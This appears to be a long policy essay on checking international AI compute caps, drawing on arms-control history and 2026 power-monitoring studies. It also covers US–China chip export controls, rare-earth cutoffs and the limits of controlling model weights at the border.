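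Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, so spies and newspapers could keep count, and the naval treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain refused to allow them because its stocks of war material were so low that inspectors would have revealed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". France would then have stopped believing in Britain's promise to defend it.

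The third case is the Cold War. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for what became the INF Treaty, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspections of its own factories on those terms. It later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing how the permitted ones worked. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from outside, and Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

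Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The fear of inspections may not have caused all of it. Germany and Japan wanted to expand in the 1930s, and better inspections would hardly have changed that. The INF case is the most convincing because the rivals and the missiles stayed the same while the inspections changed, although the Soviet Union also had a new leader by then, Mikhail Gorbachev.

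### Where AI data centres fit

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain why the problem is worse for some technologies than for others, based on how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses and how far the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Technologies whose uses are hard to distinguish need closer monitoring, and monitoring highly integrated technologies exposes more information unrelated to the agreement. Vaynman and Volpe applied this framework to 24 military technologies.

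| | Used for a few purposes | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles since about 1970: several kinds of deal possible | Warships, aircraft: deals that rely on spying or restricted inspections |
| Military use hard to distinguish | Nuclear materials: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since about 1970: almost no deals |

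A technology can move between these boxes. American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964 but succeeded a few years later with SALT. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe credit changes in the missiles. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in silos, unlike the space rockets, and the Americans no longer asked for inspections. The two explanations are compatible, since satellite photographs help check a missile limit only if missiles look different from space rockets.

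By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one, and the Soviets wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle. Talks on the ban failed three times between 1978 and 1989.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the category where limits are hardest to check, because military and civilian systems will differ mainly in their code, and showing that code to a rival could expose many other weapons and products. They suggest that governments set rules for behaviour instead, although a rival can then respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

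I think this is too pessimistic about data centres. A cap on large training runs applies to civilian and military runs alike, so inspectors only have to tell large training runs from other work. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1930s, when the powers could have made limits on mechanised armies easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, at enormous cost to the civilian economy. A compute cap is less drastic because most work in data centres could continue.

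But the cap doesn't help with integration. The same cluster may serve customers, a laboratory's research and a military programme. Daley points out that a monitor checking a training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

Governments might exempt military data centres from inspection. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly provided for thorough monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. That gap was tolerable because Iran still needed nuclear material from the monitored plants to build a bomb. But a military data centre with enough chips could carry out a banned run without any outside supplies, so the exemption would be safe only for sites too small for such a run.

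### How many chips a banned run needs

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A chip rated at 10¹⁵ operations a second, used at 40% of its capacity, performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. A run at that limit would take one such chip 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or about 2.9 million days. About 32,000 chips could finish it in 90 days. An exempt site with 5,000 chips would need about 19 months, which looks like a reasonable safety margin.

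The margin doesn't last if algorithms keep improving. At the rate the MIRI drafters cite, the compute needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year.

| Years after signing | Operations for the same result | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Days needed on 32,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 90 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,700 | 30 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 400 | About 1 |

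After two years, the run needs only one-ninth of the permitted compute, so it is legal. The exempt site with 5,000 chips could finish it in about nine weeks.

Lowering the threshold every year to keep up would bring more and smaller data centres under inspection, including many that belong to universities and ordinary businesses. Cheating would also get faster, because the cluster that once needed 90 days to train the banned model would need only ten, so monthly inspections could easily come too late. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the agreement would require more and more transparency, while nothing would raise the amount of monitoring that states can safely accept.

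The rate is only an estimate, and a cap might slow it, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. But compute also becomes a less reliable measure because, as Daley notes, some models gain new abilities when they spend more computation on each answer, without further training. He still defends a threshold in the near term, as a warning sign that inspectors can observe.

### What monitors could look at

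Counting chips is not enough to check the compute used in a training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), divides the job into four parts. A verifier has to confirm that developers produced their declared models in the way they say, that these models have the required properties, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data centre. The verifier needs to do all four well, because a cheat will exploit whichever it checks worst.

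Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle be sufficient on its own. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers much of the same material and adds the methods in the last two rows.

| Method | What monitors observe | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records a chip keeps of its own work | Code, data and models, if the protection fails | Simple versions exist; serious security problems remain |
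| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Code and data, if the protection fails | Need development; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters, plus re-running samples of declared work | Electricity use; selected computations | Timing and scale of work; the samples | Need sensors and computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblowers | What staff report | Whatever staff know | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
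| Interviews | What staff answer | Trade secrets, if questions stray | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, agents' reports | Whatever the agencies can find | In use; hard for third parties to check |
| Physical inspection | Number and location of chips | Size and layout of the site | Could start at once |
| Slow links between groups of chips | The connections themselves | Little beyond the layout | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |

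Scher and Thiergart would find hidden data centres by following chips from the factory, because a search for large buildings could miss a training run spread over many sites. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared building and install cameras to make sure none left. Future chips could report their location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since the delay limits how far a chip can be from each server. This needs no visits, but anyone who extracts a chip's secret key can fake its location.

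Once monitors know where the chips are, they can track how they are used. The data centre records what each chip did, and the verifier re-runs a sample of that work to see whether it gets the same results. The data centre passes if the unexplained chip hours are too few for a banned run. The sample may contain a company's code and data, so both governments would need a computer for the re-runs that neither could use to steal them, and nobody has built one yet.

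Nuclear inspectors face the same difficulty with warheads, because a measurement detailed enough to prove that a warhead is real may also reveal its design. American laboratories developed "information barriers", which take the measurement but keep the data inside a protected system. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) explains that the data are so detailed that it is hard to prove no secret has escaped, and looks for a method that relies less on trusted electronics.

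Network taps could work similarly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a short, timestamped digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. If the verifier later asks, the operator must show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. Finding any computers outside the declared cluster would require other methods.

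Limiting the connections between chips is a cruder method, which makes it more attractive. Chips that train a model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while a model that answers questions sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Such groups could serve customers but couldn't efficiently join a large training run, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code. The groups would have to shrink as algorithms improve, though.

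Scher and Thiergart are hopeful overall because inspectors with more physical access can often make up for missing technology, but that access is what governments are most reluctant to give. The United States and China may also object to different things. American companies work in a more open society, so China can learn more about them without inspections, and whistleblowers can speak more safely. In the Cold War, a similar difference led Washington to favour cooperative inspections and Moscow to resist them. But American laboratories are ahead, so they have more worth stealing.

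A neutral inspectorate might help by telling each side only whether the other has complied. Coe and Vaynman list this among the ways to ease the trade-off between checking compliance and protecting secrets. But both governments would have to believe that spies couldn't penetrate the inspectorate, and Iraq's experience with UN inspectors is a reason to doubt that.

A ban on research would be much harder to check than a cap on training runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that this research needs relatively few chips and has no other large physical footprint. It suggests reading published papers, as the IAEA does for nuclear science, but a secret project wouldn't publish any.

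### Power meters on trial

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that identifying a chip's work from its power use would be difficult if a government was trying to hide the work. Researchers tested this in 2026 and got better results than Scher and Thiergart had expected.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the electric current flowing into a chip. Their software distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, even for families of models it had not seen before. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings from the chips themselves and reached 98% across nine types of chip. Their tests included 59 workloads that disguised training as something else. Most disguises failed in both studies, but the best one in Rahman and Tajdari's tests cut detection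 to 43%. A similar disguise cut detection to between 48% and 88% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, though a second check brought their detection back to at least 98%.

These systems learn from examples of banned work, so they may miss an unfamiliar disguise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current that one Nvidia H200 chip drew during permitted work and set a monitor to flag anything different. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm during 8.8 hours of declared work.

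If the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier is recording the permitted work, the monitor may later treat training as normal and fail to flag it. Kimpson used a small model on a single chip and did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise in response to the monitor.

False alarms would also be a problem at full scale. If each of 32,000 chips raised one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would get about 3,600 an hour, though the 8.8-hour figure is unreliable because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large run would set off thousands of chips together.

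One power meter for a whole building would be much less intrusive than a probe on every chip. In a large training run, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, roughly once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Answering ordinary user requests doesn't produce this rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows the rhythm even when it drifts. In simulations, the software detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms 1% of the time.

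The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the software still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93–267%. In the example above, a cheater would need about 62,000 to 117,000 chips instead of 32,000.

That is a real deterrent, but if algorithms improve threefold each year, the gains would offset the extra cost in about seven to fourteen months. Other machinery with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms, and nobody has yet tested the method on a real data centre.

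### Who decides what is good enough

Even a thoroughly tested meter would leave some doubt, and governments would have to decide how much to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on this in 1963, when they were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so both sides expected some inspections on the ground. As Daley recounts, Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Inspections gave reassurance but also opportunities to spy, and each government based its number on a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept, not on seismology. They also disagreed about procedures and wording. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspection.

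Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley argues that scientists can establish what an instrument is able to detect, but not what counts as "adequate" verification. Opponents of a full test ban emphasised that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible, but they assumed ideal conditions for cheating. Supporters emphasised how hard it would be and the consequences of being caught.

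The power meter could start the same argument, and both sides would have a point. A supporter of a treaty would say that an 87% chance of detection in one day makes a 90-day run almost impossible to hide. An opponent would answer that a disguise that works one day will probably work the next, and that the 87% figure comes from a simulation.

Daley argued in August 2026 that these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors can see. That leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, and politicians on the other side use the doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

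Better technology doesn't necessarily break this cycle, because AI that is good at spotting a banned run is also good at inferring other things from the same data. A few years of power readings might reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments or how reliable its chips are. The laboratory also has to consider what future systems could infer from readings its rival has stored.

Daley has no AI treaty to test this on, and the INF talks show that negotiators can sometimes reverse the cycle by asking for less. He proposes monitors that physically can't transmit more than the answer to an agreed question, and that let the inspected side check what they collected. He also wants a panel trusted by both sides to test claims about evasion before politicians rely on them, without publishing instructions for cheating. Monitors also need to be fast, because an alarm is too late if someone has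 already trained and copied the model.

Seismologists have done this kind of joint work before. The Group of Scientific Experts, which first met in Geneva in 1976, spent two decades developing and testing methods that became part of the verification system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its members kept working even in years when governments were not negotiating a ban. Daley warns that the work on AI can't take two decades, and that the seismologists had existing arms control institutions to rely on. He suggests short rounds of testing that could begin unofficially, with each country running its own trials in parallel. For example, American and Chinese engineers could put the same type of meter on their own data centres and compare how often the meters were right, without showing each other any code.

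## Does cutting off chips or minerals win concessions?

Cutting off a supply can do a rival great harm without winning a concession. The harm is greatest when few suppliers control the good and buyers have no substitute, which Ding and Dafoe call the dependency logic. Whether the harm leads to a concession depends largely on how long the target needs to adapt. Suppose a cutoff costs the target $2 billion a month and it needs ten months to find another source. Holding out then costs it $20 billion, so it will refuse any demand that would cost more than that to meet. If it has five months of supplies stockpiled, holding out costs only $10 billion.

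### Nitrates and oil

Germany imported almost 800,000 tonnes of Chilean nitrate in 1913. When the British blockade stopped the shipments the next year, officials in Berlin thought they had enough for about six months of war. But in 1913 the chemical company BASF had opened the first large plant for making ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and by May 1915 it was turning ammonia into nitrate for explosives. The army got what it needed, while farmers went short of fertiliser, which worsened Germany's food shortages. The cutoff weakened Germany without ending the war, and it gave Germany a reason to expand the synthetic nitrogen industry, which later ruined Chile's nitrate trade.

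Japan bought about 80% of its oil from the United States. In July 1940 Washington restricted exports of aviation fuel of 87 octane or more, so Japan bought fuel just below the limit. A year later, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, President Roosevelt froze Japan's money in the United States. He seems to have meant to let some oil through, but his officials would not release the money to pay for it, so the freeze became an embargo. Britain and the Dutch East Indies cut Japan off too.

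The United States wanted Japan to withdraw from Indochina and China, but Japan's leaders valued keeping those territories more than peace with America. They had oil for perhaps 18 months of war, and their navy would grow weaker with each month they waited. In December 1941 they attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet away while they seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. The embargo deprived Japan of oil as effectively as a cutoff can, but it helped bring on the war American officials had hoped to avoid.

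In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab producers cut their oil output and banned shipments to the United States and the Netherlands for supporting Israel. At their deepest, the cuts removed roughly 7% of the world's oil supply, and the price rose from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12. The ban did less damage than the cuts because oil companies rerouted oil from elsewhere.

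The producers had demanded that Israel leave all the land it occupied in 1967. They got much less, although the United States helped arrange an Israeli withdrawal from the Suez Canal. Japan, which depended on Middle Eastern oil, called for Israel to withdraw and got better treatment in return. The producers lifted the ban on the United States in March 1974. Importers spent the next decade drilling in Alaska and the North Sea, building nuclear power stations and making cars more efficient. OPEC's share of world output fell from about half in 1973 to under 30% in 1985.

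A chip cutoff works more slowly than any of these because the target keeps the chips it already has. It should therefore be better at holding a rival back than at winning concessions. The reverse should be true of a minerals cutoff, because a factory that runs out of magnets stops within weeks.

### Four years of American chip rules

The first broad controls, in October 2022, barred sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 exchanged 600 gigabytes a second, so the company slowed it to 400 and sold it in China as the A800. In October 2023 the US government dropped the limit on data exchange and tightened the limits on calculation, which barred the A800 and its successor, the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the calculating speed of the company's best chip at the time but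 faster memory, making it better suited to running models than to training them. Both times Nvidia responded by selling chips that stayed within the limits, much as Japan had bought fuel that stayed within American limits in 1940.

Washington also restricted the machines needed to make advanced chips. According to *Tech War 2.0* (Teer, 2025), the Netherlands had withheld permission to sell ASML's best lithography machines to China since 2019, and joined the United States and Japan in restricting some older ones in 2023. In December 2024 the Biden administration added controls on the fast memory that AI chips need.

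The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce Biden's diffusion rule, but did not formally repeal it until November 2026. In between, data centres in countries such as Singapore expanded and Chinese companies rented computing power there, according to *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*, a Romanian news article.

Policy on direct sales changed direction several times. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, by Becher, recounts that the administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. In December Trump offered China the H200, which calculates almost seven times as fast as the H20. Since January 2026 officials have reviewed applications to sell it case by case instead of refusing them by default. The conditions listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments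 to China* include a cap on sales to China at half the quantity the seller ships to American customers, and testing of the chips by an independent laboratory in the United States.

Congressional figures show that the administration approved almost 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but Beijing let in far fewer. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company was allowed up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and around 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong.

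Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 80,000 chips. If the estimate of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is right, most of that stock must have come from earlier quarters or other sellers. On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping these products to China. The company gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

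A new rule took effect two days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it covers large-scale remote use of GPUs by Chinese companies and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except when the buyer belongs to an American company. The US government fears that dealers in these countries pass chips on to China. The rule also makes it harder for factories abroad to produce advanced chips for designers that the US government has not approved.

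### What China got for its minerals

China has required export licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023. In December 2024 it banned sales of these metals and antimony to the United States, in retaliation for tighter American chip rules. In April 2025, after Trump announced his global tariffs, it required licences for seven rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. Teer puts China's share of world production at 98% for gallium, 94% for germanium and 71% for mined rare earths.

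China's rare-earth controls worked quickly. Ford had to close a car factory in Chicago for a week in May because it couldn't get magnets. The controls also cost China little. American imports of rare-earth compounds and metals were worth only about $170 million in 2024, whereas Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion when Washington blocked exports of its H20 chip.

When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of the deal over magnets. Teer concludes that China forced Washington to bargain over controls it had called non-negotiable. The timing supports him, but Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) gives much of the credit to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who personally persuaded Trump that it was better for China to depend on American chips than to go without them. Teer himself says Trump had little interest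 in containing Chinese technology, so Trump may not have needed much persuading.

The clearest exchange came that autumn. In late September the Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its trade blacklist to foreign companies at least half owned by listed firms. On 9 October China announced that it would control even foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, three weeks later, and each side suspended its new measure for a year. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) describes this as a direct swap. It was a real bargain, but it mostly returned both sides to their early September positions.

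The three summits of 2026 extended this truce but did not settle the dispute over chips. Besides the agreements on AI risk, The Straits Times lists new trade and investment bodies and a $30 billion framework for lowering tariffs. The main measures stood as follows in December 2026.

| Measure | Introduced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US ban on selling China the most advanced AI chips | October 2022 | In force |
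| US case-by-case licences for the H200 | January 2026 | In force, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| US Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| US licences for five more countries and remote use | November 2026 | In force |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths | April 2025 | In force |
| Wider Chinese rare-earth controls | October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
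| Chinese ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the US | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on dual-use goods for the US military | December 2024 | In force |

China's power to cut off minerals did not prevent the American rule of November 2026. China's commerce ministry said the rule broke an understanding between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its pause on the mineral ban, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*. A Chinese trade researcher told Global Times, in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), that this showed goodwill. More likely, China feared further escalation. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that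 Trump was Xi's best option, because others in the administration wanted tougher controls. A supplier can't often threaten a cutoff if it would also end a truce the supplier values.

The threat will also weaken as buyers adapt, though probably slowly. After China restricted rare earths during a dispute with Japan in 2010, Japan invested in an Australian producer and, over more than a decade, cut its dependence on China from about 90% to about 60%. The Pentagon has bought a large stake in the company that runs the Mountain Pass mine in California and signed a ten-year purchase agreement with it. China also does most of the refining, which is harder to replace than mining.

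### Slowing China, bargaining and raising money

American officials often mix two conflicting aims for the chip controls, slowing China and winning concessions from it. Since 2025 they have added a third, raising money, which works only if the chips are sold.

The strongest evidence is that cutting off chips slows China's AI development. Chinese developers rent chips abroad, but not enough to close the United States' fivefold lead in computing power. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of them that year. Huawei later reportedly planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Each 910C has roughly 80% of the calculating speed of Nvidia's H200.

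By that measure, Huawei's output in 2025 equalled about 160,000 H200s. The 900,000 American chips approved in six months would have supplied more than five times as much computing power if they had all arrived. Even Huawei's output depended partly on foreign manufacturing. CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimated that Huawei had used front companies to obtain over two million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, two of which go into each Ascend 910C) from TSMC.

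Smuggling is harder to measure. CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting about $2.5 billion of technology to China. If all of it was eight-chip servers at about $300,000 each, that would be about 67,000 chips. These quantities are large compared with Huawei's output, but small compared with what Washington has approved for sale. The licence terms therefore matter more than smuggling, at least if Beijing ever lets the chips in.

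The controls have a mixed record as bargaining chips. The Affiliates Rule got China to suspend its October restrictions, though the rule had helped provoke them. Access to the H20 helped restore the supply of magnets. China made no known concession in return for access to the H200, and then limited imports of it. Chinese officials had already discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. For many people in China, the word recalled the opium that Britain forced it to accept in the nineteenth century. Access to chips is worth little in a negotiation if the other side thinks accepting them will make it dependent.

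Raising money is the weakest justification, because the sums are too small to base a security policy on. The US government let Nvidia sell the H20 on condition that the company hand over 15% of the proceeds, and it wanted 25% for the H200. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the export control law forbids fees for licence applications, which is probably why the government charges an import tariff on H200s when they pass through the United States for testing. Even a 25% charge on all of Nvidia's $2.4 billion in quarterly sales would have raised $600 million, about what the government collects from all sources in an hour.

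### Do the controls speed up substitution?

People who think the controls work can point to Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was never money but the ban on advanced chips. Chinese firms rent computing power abroad, and smugglers sell chips at high prices. Few people would take these risks if Chinese chips were good enough and plentiful. Chinese factories also can't buy the lithography machines that TSMC uses, and building a copy is far harder than designing a chip. Teer notes that the foreign machines already in China need servicing and spare parts, so the United States and its allies could halt some existing production, at least for a time, by withholding both.

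Critics reply that the controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers with nowhere else to go, which no subsidy could do. Before 2022, Chinese laboratories had little reason to choose Huawei, because its chips were slower and its software was harder to use. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but James also found that Chinese chips dominated the market when the first H200s arrived in August 2026. Huang and other business figures close to Trump argue that selling good American chips weakens China's incentive to make its own. *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China's chip access* (2026) contrasts their view with that of members of Congress who want to cut off China's supply.

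Phenomenal World also argues that DeepSeek's success counts against the controls whether or not the company obeyed them. If it did, Chinese companies don't need the best American chips, and if it used smuggled chips, the controls don't work. The most likely explanation, which this argument leaves out, is that DeepSeek bought its chips through a loophole. It reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell in China until October 2023. Its success with those chips is little evidence of how it would do after the loophole closed.

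Both sides could be right at different times. Suppose that without controls China would import 100 units of computing power a year and make 10, with its own production growing 40% a year. Controls cut imports to 30 units a year but raise the growth of China's own production to 80%.

| Year | New supply without controls | New supply with controls | Total so far without controls | Total so far with controls |
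|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 40 | 110 | 40 |
| 3 | 120 | 62 | 344 | 150 |
| 5 | 138 | 135 | 609 | 374 |
| 6 | 154 | 219 | 763 | 593 |
| 7 | 175 | 370 | 939 | 963 |

In this invented example, the controls hold China back for five years and then leave it with a larger yearly supply than it would have had. If they raised growth only to 50%, that crossover would come in the ninth year. The argument over substitution is therefore partly about timing. Someone who expects the next three years to decide the AI race should favour the controls even if they help Huawei in the long run. The later years are a much greater concern for anyone who expects the contest to last decades, like the spread of electricity.

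The most useful missing number is how many working AI chips Chinese factories make each month from their own dies, counting only those with enough fast memory to be usable. Huawei's sales figures don't show this because they include chips made with stockpiled dies from TSMC. A forecast based on those figures would overstate the growth of Chinese production.

Even a rapid rise in Chinese chip output wouldn't prove that the controls had caused it. China launched its "Made in China 2025" programme seven years before the first broad chip controls and would have subsidised chipmaking anyway. Researchers could compare Chinese producers' gains in market share for AI chips with their gains for chips that China can still import freely. If the gains were about equal, the controls probably made little difference. A much faster gain in AI chips would support the critics.

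H200 sales are a poor measure of whether Chinese companies still prefer American chips, because Beijing limited imports. Companies' orders from before the limits and the prices they pay for H200s inside China would be better evidence. A high price would suggest that Chinese chips are still poor substitutes.

### Trading a control that protects national security

Trading away an export control that was justified on security grounds can make people suspect that security was never the reason, though that isn't always fair. Rare-earth magnets go into missiles and fighter aircraft, so trading access to a mid-range chip for a supply of magnets may leave the United States safer. The 2018 law behind American export controls also lets the government restrict exports for foreign policy reasons as well as national security, and bargaining with a rival is part of foreign policy.

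Taking a share of the proceeds has no such defence. A chip that would help the Chinese armed forces helps them just as much after Nvidia has paid 25%. A reasonable test is whether the government gets something in return that reduces that danger or a comparable one, as it does with magnets but not with soybean purchases or tariff revenue.

Trading away export controls also affects governments outside the bargain. Washington asked the Netherlands and Japan to give up sales to China for the sake of a shared military advantage. Teer complains that it then cleared the way for American companies while keeping the power to block European ones. That makes it harder for a Dutch minister to defend ASML's lost sales on security grounds. Washington needs Dutch support because it can't control ASML's machines effectively alone, and they are probably the hardest part of the supply chain for China to replace.

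In BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the Commerce Department gave no substantive reason for extending the suspension of the Affiliates Rule, only that the earlier suspension was about to end. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* advises exporters that when the rule takes effect may depend as much on trade diplomacy as on compliance policy. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. If that is true, it suggests that case-by-case review was less strict than the published conditions.

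China has the opposite worry, that Washington will not keep a control lifted. China can easily reverse its side of the bargain, and Washington can easily reinstate the Affiliates Rule, because both governments suspended their measures without repealing them. Each can therefore reimpose its measures if the other cheats, and each short extension of the truce renews that threat. But Washington can also tighten a different control while honouring the letter of the truce, as it did with the November rule, three days before the Shenzhen summit. Its press release, BIS (2026), announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads this unusual remark as a sign that agencies disagreed over whether to issue the rule. In 1941, too, officials made a president's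 measure harsher than he seems to have intended, and Tokyo could not tell whose policy it was facing.

The United States could protect its credibility by deciding in advance which controls it is willing to trade. It would not bargain over controls on chipmaking machines and the most advanced chips, since these do the most to slow China. It could bargain over rules that a government can suspend and restore, like the Affiliates Rule. H200s belong closer to the first group than their age suggests, because if the truce collapses, the United States can't take back chips already running in Chinese data centres, while China can still stop its next shipment of gallium.

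## Can data, algorithms and model weights be controlled at the border?

Model weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are much easier to move across a border than chips. At one byte per weight, a model with one trillion weights takes up about one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive the size of a phone, and sending it over a one-gigabit-per-second internet connection takes a little over two hours. The owner still has the original after someone copies it. The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used for its V3 model would fill 256 servers, which weigh about 33 tonnes in total at 130 kilograms each. The finished model has 671 billion weights, which would take up about two-thirds of a terabyte at one byte each.

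Customs officers can do little about files, so governments make rules for the people and companies that hold them. American export law treats emailing controlled technology abroad as an export, and usually treats showing it to a foreigner inside the United States the same way. These rules work best on companies that have a business to lose, and do much less to stop thieves or people who publish a file before the government acts.

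### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States tried for years to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad. Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. American intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages, so the State Department listed strong encryption as a munition and required exporters to get a licence. It readily approved mass-market products only if their keys were 40 bits or shorter.

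Netscape offered Americans 128-bit keys in its web browser, but foreigners got a version with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in August 1995 a French student broke one in eight days by trying them on about 120 workstations and two larger computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long.

The rules were hard to apply to something people could print. In 1994 the State Department let an engineer, Phil Karn, export a textbook on cryptography but not a floppy disk containing the same code. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program, PGP, spread over the internet soon after he wrote it in 1991. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. By then, people all over the world had the program.

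Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department told him he would need a licence, so he sued in 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. She also found the licensing system unlawful because officials had no deadline for a decision and applicants could not appeal to a court. President Clinton moved the controls to the Commerce Department, but Patel ruled against the new version too. An appeals court agreed with her by two votes to one in May 1999. The court then withdrew its ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

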